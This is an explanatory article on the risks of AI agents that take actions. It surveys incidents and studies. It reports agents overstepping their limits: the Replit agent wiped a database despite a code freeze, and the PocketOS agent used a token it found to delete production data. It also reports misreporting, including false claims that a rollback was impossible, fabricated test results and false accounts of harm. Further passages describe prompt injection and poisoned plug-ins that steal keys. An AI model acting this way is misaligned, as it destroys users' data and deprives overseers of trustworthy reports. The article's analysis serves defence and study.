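# Risks of AI agents that act: erroneous operations, malicious extensions and the failure of isolation between applications

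## What changes when an AI system acts instead of advising

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out a task by taking actions through software, observing the results and choosing the next action. It usually consists of a language model, which produces text, and a surrounding program called the harness, which turns some of that text into commands and passes the results back to the model. Agents edit code, sort mail, order groceries and operate phone apps, using the permissions of the person or device they serve. This creates three risks: an agent can do damage by mistake, an outsider can steer it through hostile content or a malicious add-on, and an agent that works across many applications can undo the barriers that normally keep them apart.

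The term "AI agent" has no settled definition. *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of large AI developers, gives a working description of an agent as a system that uses outside tools to pursue a goal for a user. The *Advisory on Cybersecurity Risks of OpenClaw* (2026), from Singapore's Cyber Security Agency, distinguishes agents, which form plans and act on them, from conventional AI tools, which respond to a single prompt.

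*(A)I Sees What You Don't* (Zhang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) describes how a typical phone agent works when it runs on a computer connected to the phone. The user only has to type a task, such as checking the train times from Tokyo to Osaka. The agent requests a screenshot, numbers the buttons and fields in it, and sends the picture to a model that can interpret images, along with the task and a history of earlier actions. The model returns a short structured decision, for instance "tap element 3". The agent converts that into touch coordinates, the phone carries out the tap, and the agent takes a new screenshot. The cycle repeats until the model signals that the task is complete, an error stops it, or it reaches a preset number of rounds.

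Suppose someone types "clear out my old invoices". A chatbot advises them to look in the downloads folder and the mailbox, sort by date, keep whatever the tax office may still ask for, and delete the rest. When the person opens the folder, they may notice that one of the old invoices is still unpaid, or that a file with "invoice" in its name is the template they use every month. An agent given the same request lists the files, picks those whose names and dates seem to fit, deletes them, looks at the folder again and moves on to the mailbox.

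The request leaves open how old is old enough, whether a quotation counts as an invoice, and whether "clear out" means delete or archive. With the chatbot, the person settles these questions file by file, whereas the agent settles them as it acts and the person finds out afterwards.

When an AI system acts instead of advising, a person no longer reads each proposal and decides whether to carry it out. Bad advice has no effect until somebody acts on it, whereas an agent's mistake can delete a file within a second. Agents also issue commands faster than users can inspect them, which makes the problem worse. Errors can also go unnoticed because the agent checks the result of each step itself before continuing. If it has deleted the wrong files, it finds no invoices in the folder, just as it would if the task had succeeded, and carries on.

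The distinction between advising and acting is not always clear. A person who pastes a chatbot's command into a terminal without reading it skips the human review that would normally come before the action, and a developer can restore that review by making an agent ask for approval before it acts. But approval requests help only if users read them, and the Frontier Model Forum warns that when people click through them, only an illusion of oversight may remain.

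### How agents reach the machine

The damage a mistake can do depends partly on how the agent acts. *AOHP* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a version of Android modified for agents. They can act through software interfaces, the command line, a structured description of the screen, or the screen as a person sees it.

On desktop computers and servers, agents rely heavily on shell commands and software interfaces (APIs). A shell command is a line of text that the operating system executes, for example to copy or delete a folder, install a program, or send a file to an address. An agent with a shell can read and change files with the same permissions as its user account, and one command can affect thousands of files. An API usually gives narrower access. It is a set of functions that a service offers to other programs, such as "list messages" and "delete message" for a mail provider.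 The agent can call only those functions, and only on the data that its login covers. Neither method requires the screen, so a user sitting at the computer may see nothing happen.

Phones are more awkward because their operating systems keep apps apart and give ordinary apps no dedicated channel for taking commands from an agent. Zhang and colleagues point out that independent developers therefore use channels meant for other purposes. One is the accessibility service, which Android's official documentation, *AccessibilityService*, reserves for helping users with disabilities. Android notifies such a service when the user clicks a button or moves to another field, and the service can ask to read the contents of the active window. It starts only if the user switches it on in the phone's settings. According to *Input Injection*, an entry in MITRE ATT&CK's public catalogue of attack techniques,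 the same access lets an app click, press the back button and type into text fields on the user's behalf. Password managers fill in forms this way, but malicious apps can also use it, and the entry gives the example of stealing money from a PayPal account.

The other borrowed channel is the debugging connection that Android provides for app developers. Once the user has enabled it, an agent on a connected computer can take screenshots and send back taps, swipes and text, as in the train example above. This works because the debugging shell has a privilege that ordinary apps lack. *Change input injection security model to require INJECT_EVENTS permission*, Pradhan's revision to Android's source code, introduced a permission requirement for event injection, which means sending artificial taps and keystrokes that apps receive as if a user had made them. Android gives this permission to the system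 and to the debugging shell.

A phone maker can also give an agent this permission directly. ZTE did so with the Nubia M153, launched on 1 December 2025 with a built-in assistant from ByteDance, the owner of TikTok. Li, Lv and Zheng (2025), in *WeChat, Chinese Banking Apps Block ByteDance's New AI Mobile Agent*, cite industry experts who say that this assistant, Doubao, can read the screen and simulate touches, which in effect lets it control the phone. One of them described it as configured "as if it were part of the operating system". ByteDance's team agreed that the permission is system-level, but said the assistant uses it only with the user's explicit consent and does not make payments or pass identity checks for the user. That limit is ByteDance's own rule, and the permission itself allows a tap on "pay" just as it allows a tap on "next song".

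Google has been building two ways for AI agents to use Android apps. *The Intelligent OS* (McCullough, 2026) describes AppFunctions, which lets developers declare particular functions, such as a photo search, for agents to call. For apps without such functions, a second system lets Google's assistant, Gemini, operate their ordinary screens. Google planned to launch this system as a beta with selected food delivery, grocery and ride-hailing apps in the United States and Korea. The user can watch the task or take over at any point, and Google designed Gemini to alert the user before it completes a purchase.

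### Permissions, credentials and least privilege

A permission is what the operating system, an account or a credential lets a program read or do. A credential is proof of identity that gives access to an account, such as a password or one of the long strings of characters, called keys and tokens, that programs use instead of passwords. A credential gives the same access to whoever presents it, so an agent that holds the user's full mail credential can do anything in the mailbox that the user can.

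Security engineers have long followed the rule of least privilege, which says that a program should hold only the permissions its task needs. The invoice agent needs to list the files in one folder and move some of them, but it doesn't need the family photos, the bank login or the right to install software. In practice, agents often get far more access than they need, usually without anyone having decided that they should. Goel (2026) uses the term "ambient authority" in *Security Risks in Tool-Enabled AI Agents* for the keys, network access and execution rights that happen to be present where an agent runs and that every tool it uses inherits. Goel models an agent as a language model M, a set of tools T, an environment E and an authority P. Risk arises when P exceeds the minimum the task requires and spreads through the tools.

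Goel also tested this by giving an agent built on OpenAI's GPT-5.1 a task that required only reading and writing files, along with access to a shell. In four of ten runs, the agent went beyond the scope of the task, typically by using the shell. Ten runs of a model that OpenAI has since replaced can't establish a general rate, but they show that an agent may use a permission it doesn't need simply because it is available.

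Removing an agent's spare permissions is sometimes easy, and then there is little reason not to do it. But greater access increases both the agent's usefulness and the damage a failure could cause. An assistant that updates a calendar from the inbox every morning needs standing access to both, and the Frontier Model Forum concedes that granting permissions for one task and revoking them straight afterwards would hinder this kind of recurring work.

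### OpenClaw and the official warnings

OpenClaw is the agent that made this a matter for governments. Peter Steinberger, an Austrian programmer, published the first version in November 2025. The project was called Clawdbot and then Moltbot before it took its present name at the end of January 2026. It is free, open-source software that runs on the user's own computer, takes requests through chat apps such as WhatsApp and Telegram, and relies on an outside model such as Claude or GPT for its reasoning. Users can extend it with skills, which are files of written instructions, often with scripts. Palo Alto Networks' *OpenClaw (formerly Moltbot, Clawdbot) May Signal the Next AI Security Crisis* (2026) quotes the OpenClaw creators' slogan, "the AI that actually does things", and reports that the project gained over 85,000 stars (bookmarks on the code-sharing site GitHub) in about a week. By 2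 March it had 247,000.

By default, OpenClaw also inherits the privileges of the account that installs it, according to *Responsible Deployment of OpenClaw* (2026) by Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority. So it can open any file the user can open, including the keys and session data that OpenClaw itself stores. Users can confine it to a sandbox, a walled-off area for running programs, but they have to turn the sandbox on. Version 2.0, released on 30 August 2026, still leaves it off by default.

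Thailand's computer emergency response team published a warning, ThaiCERT's *OpenClaw* (2026), on 25 February. CNCERT, its Chinese counterpart, followed on 10 March with a short notice on the safe use of the software, CNCERT's *国家互联网应急中心发布关于OpenClaw安全应用的风险提示* (2026). CNCERT began with permissions. OpenClaw can access local files, read environment variables (settings in which programs often keep their keys), call outside services and install extensions, and its default security configuration is so weak that an attacker who finds one opening can easily take full control. CNCERT then listed four risks:

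- **Prompt injection.** An attacker hides instructions in a web page, and OpenClaw, on reading the page, may give away the user's system keys.
- **Misoperation.** OpenClaw misunderstands the user's instruction or intention and may completely delete emails or core production data.
- **Poisoned plug-ins.** Some skills can steal keys or install a backdoor once the user has added them.
- **Software vulnerabilities.** Attackers can exploit flaws in OpenClaw's own code to take over the system or extract private data.

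The evidence for some of the four risks is stronger than for others. CNCERT treated the last two as established. Researchers had already confirmed that some plug-ins were malicious, and several medium- and high-severity flaws were public. By late April, according to IMDA, one vulnerability database held more than 400 entries related to OpenClaw, with over 100 rated high and over ten critical. CNCERT described only what may happen through prompt injection and misoperation, without naming a victim or giving figures for either.

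CNCERT's advice is also uneven, because most of it protects against attackers rather than the agent's own mistakes. It told users to keep the management port off the public internet, run OpenClaw in a container, stop storing keys in plain text, keep logs, install only signed extensions from trusted sources and apply security patches. A container does limit the damage from a mistaken command, and logs help to reconstruct what happened, but none of these measures would make OpenClaw stop before deleting the wrong mail. Two months later, IMDA addressed this gap by advising anyone deploying the agent to ask it to "clean up the folder" and check that it pauses, shows a preview and waits for approval before deleting anything.

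CNCERT's notice was one of several in China that month. CGTN reported that the industry ministry's vulnerability platform issued its own alert about default and improper configurations. *Guidelines released to curb OpenClaw security risks* (Cui, 2026) summarises the recommendations that CNCERT and the Cyberspace Security Association of China released on 22 March for individuals, companies, cloud providers and developers.

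### Three causes of harm

CNCERT's list mixes kinds of failure with methods of attack. Sorting harms by cause makes it easier to work out what to fix. The first cause is the agent's own error, which covers misoperation. The second is an outsider's influence, which covers prompt injection and poisoned plug-ins. The third is the design of the system around the agent: what the agent can reach, what it inherits, and what separates one application from another. CNCERT's notice addresses this third cause mostly in its opening lines on privileges and defaults. Software vulnerabilities also belong here because the fault lies in the surrounding code, although an attacker has to exploit them.

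*Ring-0 by Default* (2026) compares agent software with operating systems, mechanism by mechanism, and finds that agents have almost all of an operating system's functions but almost none of its protections. Of the eleven mechanisms that closely match, seven are functional and four are protective. All four protective mechanisms sit at the boundary between the agent and its host machine. The agent has no internal counterpart to privilege separation or to the transactions that let a system undo a half-finished operation.

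A bad design can do harm without any error or attacker. Goel describes a company assistant that runs on company-wide credentials. When an employee asks it for material from a repository they are not allowed to open, the assistant works as designed and fetches the material.

The same deletion can be an erroneous operation or the result of prompt injection, depending on its cause. Take an agent that consults a web page while installing a program, then deletes a file the user needed. If the page is an honest guide that tells readers to remove an old settings file, and the agent misreads it and removes the wrong one, this is an erroneous operation, meaning a harmful action that the user did not want, by an agent that no attacker has manipulated. If someone planted the instruction so that visiting agents would delete that file, it is prompt injection, even if the command is identical.

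An intermediate case arises when the guide is honest but concerns a different program, and the agent follows its instructions anyway. The agent has treated content as a command, which is the weakness that prompt injection exploits, but the case counts as an error because there was no attacker. An investigator could not determine this from the deletion alone. They would have to know who wrote the page and why, and the agent's log may contain only the page's text.

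In every version, the agent had permission to delete the file. If its permissions had been limited to the installation folder, the file would have survived whether the guide was honest or planted. The third cause, design, therefore operates alongside the other two: error or outside influence triggers the harmful action, and design determines how far it can reach. Most serious incidents will need both kinds of explanation, so a count that assigns each incident to only one of the three causes will be wrong.

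### The comparison with scripts

System administrators may find the worry exaggerated. For decades, scripts have deleted files, sent mail and moved money without human approval, and careless ones have done enormous damage. Least privilege was a rule for ordinary programs long before AI agents existed.

Software has long acted unattended, but with an AI agent the choice of action happens later. Someone who writes a script to delete invoices more than seven years old fixes the folder, the age limit and the command before the script runs. A colleague can read those lines and test them on a copy of the data. If the script is wrong, it will be wrong in the same way each time, and somebody can correct the line. With an agent, the user fixes only the request. The model picks the commands during the run, based on what it has just read, and a second run may go differently. In Goel's experiment, the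 agent overstepped in some of the ten runs and not in others, although the task and tools were the same. This flexibility is also why people want agents, since an agent can cope with an app its developer never saw, whereas a script needs explicit programming for each situation.

A well-built script responds to input only through branches that somebody wrote, though attackers have long abused programs that treat input as commands. An agent with a shell can do anything the shell can do, so a reviewer who wants to know the worst case learns little from the agent's code and has to look at its permissions. *Model-Native Computing Architecture* (2026) describes a design that responds to this problem by preventing an agent from directly carrying out any operation with side effects. The agent must first obtain a temporary token from a deterministic manager, so code written in advance makes the final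 check before a deletion.

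## Erroneous operations: what they are and how they happen

An erroneous operation is a harmful and unwanted action by an agent that no attacker has manipulated. Applied strictly, this definition has four parts. The action must have had an effect outside the conversation, and that effect must have harmed someone. The user must not have asked for the action, and would have refused it if the agent had asked first. Finally, the agent must have been working on its task, and no outsider or aim of its own can have led it to act.

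An erroneous operation is different from a failed task. If the invoice agent finds only half of the old invoices and stops, it has failed at the task, but the user has lost only some time. If it deletes all the old invoices and also the monthly template, it has completed the task but performed an erroneous operation, which a developer who counts only completed tasks will miss.

If a bookkeeper instead tells the agent to destroy invoices before an audit, the agent is doing what its user wants. The harm lies in the request, and the question is whether the agent should have refused. If the agent deletes the invoices because an attacker planted a sentence in a supplier's email, it has been hijacked. An agent with aims of its own is harder to recognise. It might delete the log of its actions so that nobody switches it off, and this would look much like an overzealous clean-up. Investigators therefore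 look for concealment and check whether the action makes sense as a step in the assigned task.

Existing classifications draw similar but not identical lines. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) catalogues 487 publicly disclosed events and reserves one class, "safety failure", for those without an adversary. That class is wider than erroneous operations because it also covers physical machines such as robots. The registry also uses categories from OWASP, a non-profit that publishes guidance on software security. These distinguish cases where an attacker redirects an agent's goal from unsafe use of a legitimate tool, abuse of credentials, and "rogue agents", whose behaviour is harmful or deceptive in its own right. An erroneous operation can involve unsafe use of a tool, misuse of a credential or both.

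It helps to know what the agent "believed" when it acted, meaning the picture of the situation that best fits its commands. Users often ask the agent afterwards why it acted, but its answer is weaker evidence than it looks, because a language model writes an explanation that fits the conversation so far, which may not match what led to the command.

### An instruction to change nothing: Replit, July 2025

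Replit is an online platform where people build software by describing what they want to an agent. Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community for people who work in business software, used it to build an app around a database of business contacts. According to a report reproduced in *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos*, Lemkin had worked with the agent for nine days and kept everything on Replit, including the database. He then told the agent to freeze the code, meaning to make no further changes. The agent also had directions to "always show all proposed changes before implementing" (SFist, 2025).

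When Lemkin returned, the agent had wiped the database. According to Fortune (2025), the lost data covered more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies. The agent later called this a "catastrophic failure of judgment" and wrote that it had acted because it "panicked". This explanation doesn't establish what the agent had inferred about the database before it ran the command.

The agent also told Lemkin that he could not roll the database back because it had destroyed every version. Lemkin tried the rollback anyway and it worked, according to his posts quoted by LatestLY. The agent was wrong about the consequences of its own action, and a user who trusted it might have given up on data that could still be recovered. The AI Incident Database's *SaaStr* page records that the agent also reportedly fabricated test results and data. These would be failures of reporting, and they matter here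 mainly because a user who receives false reports learns of the damage late.

The agent did the damage using ordinary database access, which it needed to build the app. As heise online's *Artificial intelligence* explains, Replit at the time used the same database for previews, tests and production, the live version that real users depend on, so an agent that could alter test records could also alter real ones. The freeze did not change this access. The model received the freeze as text, along with the task, the session history and the latest results, and its next command depended on all of these. Such an instruction makes a forbidden action less likely but not impossible.

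Amjad Masad, Replit's chief executive, called the deletion "unacceptable" and said the company had begun automatically separating development databases from production ones. Heise online reports that the data were real but the app was a demonstration. Lemkin recovered the data but still lost about 100 hours of work.

### A credential found along the way: PocketOS, April 2026

PocketOS makes software that car rental firms use for reservations, payments and vehicle records. Its founder, Crane, describes the incident in detail in a post, *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. The agent was Cursor, a coding tool from Anysphere, running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic supplied the model but does not operate Cursor, which some coverage got wrong. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* dates the deletion to 24 April.

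The agent was doing a routine job in PocketOS's staging environment, a separate copy of the service for trying out changes, when it ran into a credential mismatch (login details in two places did not agree). Nobody had asked it to delete anything, but it chose a fix that involved deleting a volume, a unit of storage at PocketOS's hosting company, Railway. It searched for a credential that would allow this and found a token in an unrelated file. It used the token to send a single request to Railway's API. The volume held the production database, and the deletion took nine seconds.

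The agent later said it had guessed that the deletion would affect only staging, and had not checked whether the two environments shared the volume. Such an account calls for the usual caution, but this one at least fits the commands, since deleting a broken test volume and creating a new one is a common repair. The agent also quoted the rules it had broken. One of them forbade destructive commands in git, a system for keeping past versions of code, unless the user asked for them. Any engineer would have seen that the purpose of this rule also covered deleting a Railway volume, although a literal reader could say that the rule did not apply because the deletion wasn't a git command.

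Crane and Railway give different accounts of the token. Crane says that he created it to add and remove web domains, did not know it could delete a volume, and would never have stored it if he had. He also says that every Railway token has unlimited permissions and that customers had asked for narrower ones for years. Abdelwahab, giving Railway's side in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, says that Railway did offer tokens limited to a single workspace or project, but that this one had account-wide scope, the broadest available. Abdelwahab concedes that the process for creating a token "didn't make it obvious which one to pick".

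The two accounts agree on the main point, that a token made for a small purpose could delete production data. They conflict on whether Crane could have chosen a safer one. Railway's description of the available scopes probably deserves more weight because Railway built the system, while Crane is the better witness to what a customer saw on the screen. Both also had a reason to shift the blame.

Some secondary reports are imprecise about these details. Information Age says the API was unrelated to the agent's job, whereas Crane says this about the file containing the token. The Freedom of the Press Foundation writes that the developer gave the model access to production and that the model deleted production code. Crane's post describes a deleted database, and he replied to critics who said he had granted too much access, "Didn't give it access, it found it." That may well be accurate, but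 it is a limited defence because an agent can use any credential it can read. Under the principle of least privilege, a token left in a readable file therefore counts as a permission the agent already has.

PocketOS's most recent usable backup at first appeared to be three months old. Crane restored it and spent Saturday helping rental firms reconstruct bookings from payment records, calendars and confirmation emails as their customers arrived to collect cars. Railway later recovered the missing data, apparently in full, according to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026), which reproduces Crane's announcement of 27 April. Many retellings omit this recovery. Abdelwahab explains that Railway keeps off-site copies for disasters and that the deletion had made the customer's backups look unavailable. Railway's dashboard already held deletions for 48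 hours so that users could undo them, and the company has since added the same delay to its API.

### A path that led out of the test folder: 48,000 files, September 2026

A directory junction is an entry in the Windows file system that looks like a folder but points to another folder. Opening the junction shows the contents of that folder. Developers use junctions to make a large folder available in a second place without copying it. Deleting the junction removes only the pointer, but a program that treats it as a normal folder and deletes its contents will destroy the originals.

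A developer reportedly lost files this way while using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to repair software for analysing historical stock-options data. SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions* reports that the agent completed most of its jobs. While rebuilding a testing environment, however, it followed junctions in the test folder to the live project and deleted the files there. TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’* reports that it deleted 48,218 files in 103 seconds.

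According to *Claude Deleted Files Including a Professor's Law Notes* (Cross, 2026), the developer had told the agent, "Only modify the copy, don't touch the original". If the account is right, the agent may have believed it was following that instruction. The paths in its commands began in the copy, but it was wrong about where they ended. In the Replit case, by contrast, the instruction ruled out any change. A stricter or more emphatic prohibition might have helped Lemkin, but it would have done little for this developer, because the agent was already mistaken about which folder it was changing.

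The file permissions gave the agent the same access to the copy and the original, so only the sentence in the prompt distinguished them. The deletion also damaged the project's Git repository, which stores its past versions, so badly that SC Media UK calls the file history unrecoverable. Developers on Reddit criticised the lack of a remote backup.

The only source for this story is a Reddit post that its writer has since deleted, and Cross notes that nobody has independently verified it. The mechanism is plausible, though, and other users have described similar accidents. In *Critical Data Loss Issue in Codex App for Windows*, a user of OpenAI's coding agent reports losing about 240 GB after redirecting personal folders such as Downloads to a second drive. In *CRITICAL BUG*, a user of Google's Antigravity reports that the agent misread a folder's path and directed a clean-up command at the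 root of the main drive, the folder that contains everything else.

Willison (2025) quotes a case in which the error was visible in the command itself. Claude Code ran a deletion that listed three project folders and then the two-character shorthand for the user's entire home directory. Someone reading that line before it ran could have caught the mistake. Human approval would have been a much weaker safeguard against the junction deletion, because the path looked like a normal one inside the test folder and a reader would have needed to ask Windows where it led.

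### A request to renumber pages: William Baude, November 2026

On 4 November 2026, William Baude, a law professor at the University of Chicago, asked Claude to renumber the pages in an old set of lecture notes and went to lunch. According to Cross, Baude came back to find that the agent had deleted his syllabus for the autumn term and a year of notes on constitutional law. He recovered everything from Dropbox, which keeps earlier versions of files.

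Cross's article, published on a small AI news site, relays Baude's public warning second-hand. Neither the version of Claude nor the program through which it accessed the files is public, so the cause of the error is unknown. It could have been a misread instruction, a fault in the software that handled the files, or confusion about which documents belonged to the old set. The agent evidently had permission to delete files unrelated to the task. Renumbering one set of notes requires permission to change that set, and perhaps to replace its files, but it does not require any change to a current syllabus.

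The case still suggests that people may supervise an agent too little when a request sounds harmless. They tend to watch closely when a request sounds dangerous, such as one to reorganise a company's database. A request to renumber pages sounds like an edit to a single document, so Baude had no obvious reason to stay at the desk. The possible damage depended on what else the agent could access, which was not clear from the wording of the request.

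### Tests that reached real systems

The definition is harder to apply to a group of incidents from 2026. Between 30 July and 9 September, Anthropic disclosed four cases in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The testers had told the models that they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected the test environment to the internet. In one case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository, where others could have downloaded it. UK government testers reported a fifth case. Meta and Google have also confirmed that their models entered real companies' systems during tests.

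The four cases can reasonably be treated as errors. The models were assigned to attack computer systems, and they did. But their instructions were wrong about where those systems were, and a network mistake by the people running the tests made that false information dangerous. If the instructions had been correct, the same commands would have harmed nobody. Nobody at Anthropic wanted the models to enter a stranger's servers, and no attacker had steered them there.

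Anthropic nevertheless called the behaviour misaligned, meaning that the models did not act as the company intends. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), it concluded that they discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no attempt at concealment in the four cases. On this reading, the false briefing explains why the models first believed their surroundings weren't real, but doesn't fully explain why they went on believing it. The briefing is also a much weaker excuse for what they did after seeing evidence that it was wrong.

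It is difficult to tell from outside whether the models would have stopped if someone had told them plainly that the target was real. If they would have, their false belief largely explains what they did, but if they would have continued anyway, the belief hardly mattered. Anthropic's finding lies between these possibilities. The models had evidence that the target was real but gave it too little weight, which is a fault both in how they formed the belief and in how much risk they accepted while acting on it.

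The four cases therefore meet the definition of an erroneous operation, and Anthropic's word for them, "misaligned", can also be right. "Erroneous" describes the relation between an action and what the user wanted, while "misaligned" describes a disposition in the model that made the action more likely. The models apparently pursued their assigned task, with no sign of a hidden aim, unlike an agent pursuing aims of its own. But they put finishing the task ahead of the chance that they were harming outsiders. By its own account, the PocketOS agent did something similar on a smaller scale when it assumed that a volume belonged to staging, skipped the check, and took a step that it could not reverse.

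If a wrong network setting were the only cause, correcting it would be enough. But if the models also tend to disregard awkward evidence when a task is going well, they will tend to do so in ordinary work too, where no tester is checking the network.

### Backups, permissions and the agent's judgement

Many engineers see these cases as old kinds of failure with a new cause. At least at first, Lemkin believed the agent's claim that a rollback was impossible, but The Stack points out that Replit's introductory documentation described a rollback feature that also reversed database changes. Critics on Reddit similarly faulted the developer who had no remote backup. At PocketOS, a script with the wrong volume number could have used the same token to do the same damage, and Railway's API would have executed the request just as promptly.

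An October 2026 incident in Swedish television gives this view some support, because it shows that an ordinary human mistake and a failed backup can cause a loss that people were ready to blame on an AI agent. The newspaper *Aftonbladet*, citing unnamed sources, reported that an agent had wiped the finished edit of the second season of *The Challenge Sverige* from its production company's server. Gil (2026), in *AI Agent Reportedly Deletes an Entire Season of Reality TV Show*, relayed the claim in English, while Euronews' *Did an AI agent delete an entire season* (2026) called it disputed. The broadcaster, TV4, then investigated and found that a person had deleted the show by mistake, with no AI involved, and that a backup had failed. Priestley (2026), in *No, AI didn't delete a Swedish reality TV series*, reports that the raw footage survives, but the editors have to recut the season and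 TV4 has moved the premiere to 2027.

This argument does not rule out the agent's decision as a cause of the PocketOS emergency. A narrower token or a 48-hour delay would have prevented the emergency, but so would a different decision by the agent. A competent engineer who met a login mismatch in staging, with the same token in the same file, would very probably have asked someone before deleting a volume. Railway's API had worked the same way for years with automated scripts whose commands someone had chosen in advance.

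Abdelwahab makes much of this case himself, although his article is titled "Guardrails fix that". He argues that a person who runs a command knows why they are running it, whereas an agent works from an interpretation of the task that can drift. The agent may also not correctly understand the difference between staging and production. Railway had an interest in blaming the agent, but Abdelwahab also admits that the token was too broad and the deletion too immediate, and the company changed its own product, so it was hardly just shifting the blame. Kumar and colleagues take a compatible position, calling agent failures "system failures" in which the model's behaviour combines with credentials, tools and delegated authority.

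Backups also repair less than the argument requires. Lemkin and Crane both recovered their data, but the deletion still meant about 100 hours of work for one and, for the other, a weekend of manual reconstruction for every client. Some actions can't be reversed from a backup. Restoring a mailbox does not recall a message that an agent has sent to the wrong person, and nothing that a tester restores will undo an intrusion into another company's servers. Tight permissions can prevent many such actions, but they can't stop an agent from misusing a permission that its task requires, such as an email assistant's permission to send mail.

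The agent's judgement is therefore a separate cause, and improving it is worthwhile, especially for actions that nobody can reverse, but it is not enough on its own. Lemkin had ordered a freeze, Crane had written safety rules into the project's configuration, and the developer with the junctions reports having told the agent to leave the original alone. Crane concluded that such text is "advisory, not enforcing", and that the token system and the service that carries out the deletion must enforce the rules. A better model will break written rules less often, but a token that cannot delete the production volume protects it even when the model is wrong.

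## How often agents cause damage with no attacker involved

Nobody knows how often agents cause damage by mistake in ordinary use. Researchers have collected hundreds of public reports of agents deleting, overwriting or leaking data. The reports show what goes wrong and how badly, but not how many tasks went well. Laboratory tests produce rates, some above 50%, but mostly for tasks that researchers chose because agents fail at them. The rate in ordinary use is probably far lower, but it can still matter because an agent may take thousands of actions in a week.

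### What the incident reports contain

The best-documented accidents involve files. In *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026) collected 290 public reports from February 2024 to March 2026, covering 13 agent products. Of these, 205 came from GitHub issue trackers. The researchers excluded cases in which the user had asked for the destructive action. They classed 158 as incidents with confirmed harm, 49 as exploits (demonstrated attacks), and 83 as weaknesses with no demonstrated effect.

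Their figures on impact cover the 207 incidents and exploits, and each percentage excludes reports that lacked the relevant detail. Overwriting accounted for 44%, deletion for 39%, and leaks of secrets such as passwords and keys for 17%. In 42% of cases, the harm reached beyond the project the agent was working on, to system files, the user's other files or secrets. The agent carried on as if nothing had gone wrong in 68% of cases, recognised the harm and apologised in 21%, and gave a false account in 11%. 40% of users could not fully recover their data (23% lost everything affected and 17% lost part of it), and another 29% recovered it only with substantial effort.

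Exploits make up almost a quarter of the 207, so the figures include more than accidents. Exploits probably inflate the share of leaks most, since attackers usually want credentials. Across all 290 reports, however, prompt injection contributed to only 21, while 130 involved an agent acting against the user's wishes by pursuing the wrong goal, going beyond the scope of the task or misusing a tool. In another 28 reports, the harness had condensed a long session to save space and dropped the user's instruction from the model's input. Zhong and colleagues point out that a better model alone cannot solve this problem, since the model no longer has the instruction.

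In *What Breaks When LLMs Code?*, Al Hasan and Biswas (2026) studied a wider range of failures. They started with 16,586 GitHub issues about 13 coding models and tools, used three language models to narrow these to 789, and confirmed 547 safety failures by hand. They rated the severity of 326 failures (60%) as high or critical, which on their scale means that the harm was irreversible or took extensive manual work to repair. Data loss occurred in 170 cases, security breaches in 101 and degraded systems in 411, with many cases counted in more than one category. Over 65% of the failures arose during bug fixing or setup and configuration, where an agent has to change a working system.

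The 547 include insecure code and false claims of finished work, which are not erroneous operations in the sense used here. They also include harm where nothing was deleted, as when an agent chose an enterprise-grade cloud database for a small dataset. The developer found out six months later from a $2,400 bill for something that should have cost about $30.

### Realised harm and demonstrated capability

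Realised harm is damage that a real party suffered, while demonstrated capability is damage that somebody has shown in a test to be possible. A researcher who gets an assistant to leak a dummy file has demonstrated a capability, even if the assistant is a product with millions of users.

In the registry of 487 events described earlier, Kumar and colleagues found 336 in which a system built on generative AI took the action itself. Of these, 81 (24%) involved realised harm, but that percentage mostly reflects how much security researchers publish. Vulnerability disclosures and research demonstrations made up 285 of the full 487 records but included only five cases of realised harm. The other 202 records, which covered attacks observed in the wild and failures without an adversary, included 179 cases. When Kumar and colleagues removed the ten largest sources from the 336, the share of realised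 harm rose to 40%.

Of the 81 realised harms, 34 (about two in five) had no attacker and 44 came from attacks in the wild. Wang, Alam and colleagues (2026) found a much higher share of harms without an attacker in *Replication of Agentic Security Events*. They selected 199 incidents first reported between January 2025 and October 2026. Of these, 72 caused harm in the wild, and 62 of the 72 (86%) had no attacker. The most common cause was that the agent acted on the wrong folder, database, recipient or amount.

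The gap between 42% and 86% probably comes from what each group counted. Wang and colleagues excluded incidents in which the agent's own owner was malicious, and they put attack campaigns from threat reports in a separate category. Kumar and colleagues' figure for attacks in the wild is broader. Neither percentage is therefore a reliable estimate of the share of harm that accidents cause. Both groups found that accidents are common among realised harms but rare among published demonstrations, so someone who read only security research would learn little about them. Wang and colleagues counted 89 attacks that researchers had demonstrated on shipped products, 88 of which involved an adversary.

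### Why the counts give no rate

An accident rate is the number of accidents divided by the number of actions or tasks in which one could have happened. No developer publishes the second number. Claude Code appears in 97 of the 290 reports that Zhong and colleagues collected, and Google's Gemini in 32. Claude Code may be more dangerous, but it may also have more users, longer tasks or a busier public issue tracker. The 547 failures that Al Hasan and Biswas confirmed are 3.3% of the issues they started with, but this is a share of complaints, and people who are satisfied with a task don't file one.

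People also report disasters more often than near misses. A user who loses a year of work may well post about it, while one who stops the agent just before it deletes a folder usually doesn't. Harm that nobody notices goes unreported too. Where Zhong and colleagues could tell when users noticed the harm, 83% had noticed it immediately, but that figure may be high partly because such accidents are more likely to be reported publicly. The collections therefore probably overstate how bad a typical accident is and understate how many there are.

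Growth in the number of reports is just as hard to interpret. Wang and colleagues found 13 eligible incidents without an attacker in 2025 and 77 in the first ten months of 2026. Agents may have become more likely to cause damage, but people also used them more, and journalists had more reason to write about them.

Logs of real sessions could supply the total number of sessions needed to calculate how often agents cause damage. *SWE-chat* (2026), a study of coding sessions by real users, reports that users pushed back after roughly 46% of prompts. A user may push back because the agent deleted a file or because they dislike its code, so this figure measures dissatisfaction rather than damage. Most objections probably concern ordinary faults that cause no harm.

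### Tests with harmless requests

In a laboratory, researchers know how many times they ran the agent and can inspect what it changed. In *Overeager Coding Agents*, Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built 500 scenarios in which an agent could finish a harmless task without exceeding its authority. In one, the user asks the agent to tidy a folder of five files. Two are junk, and one is the only copy of a live system's credentials but has a name that makes it look outdated. A cautious agent deletes the junk and asks about the rest.

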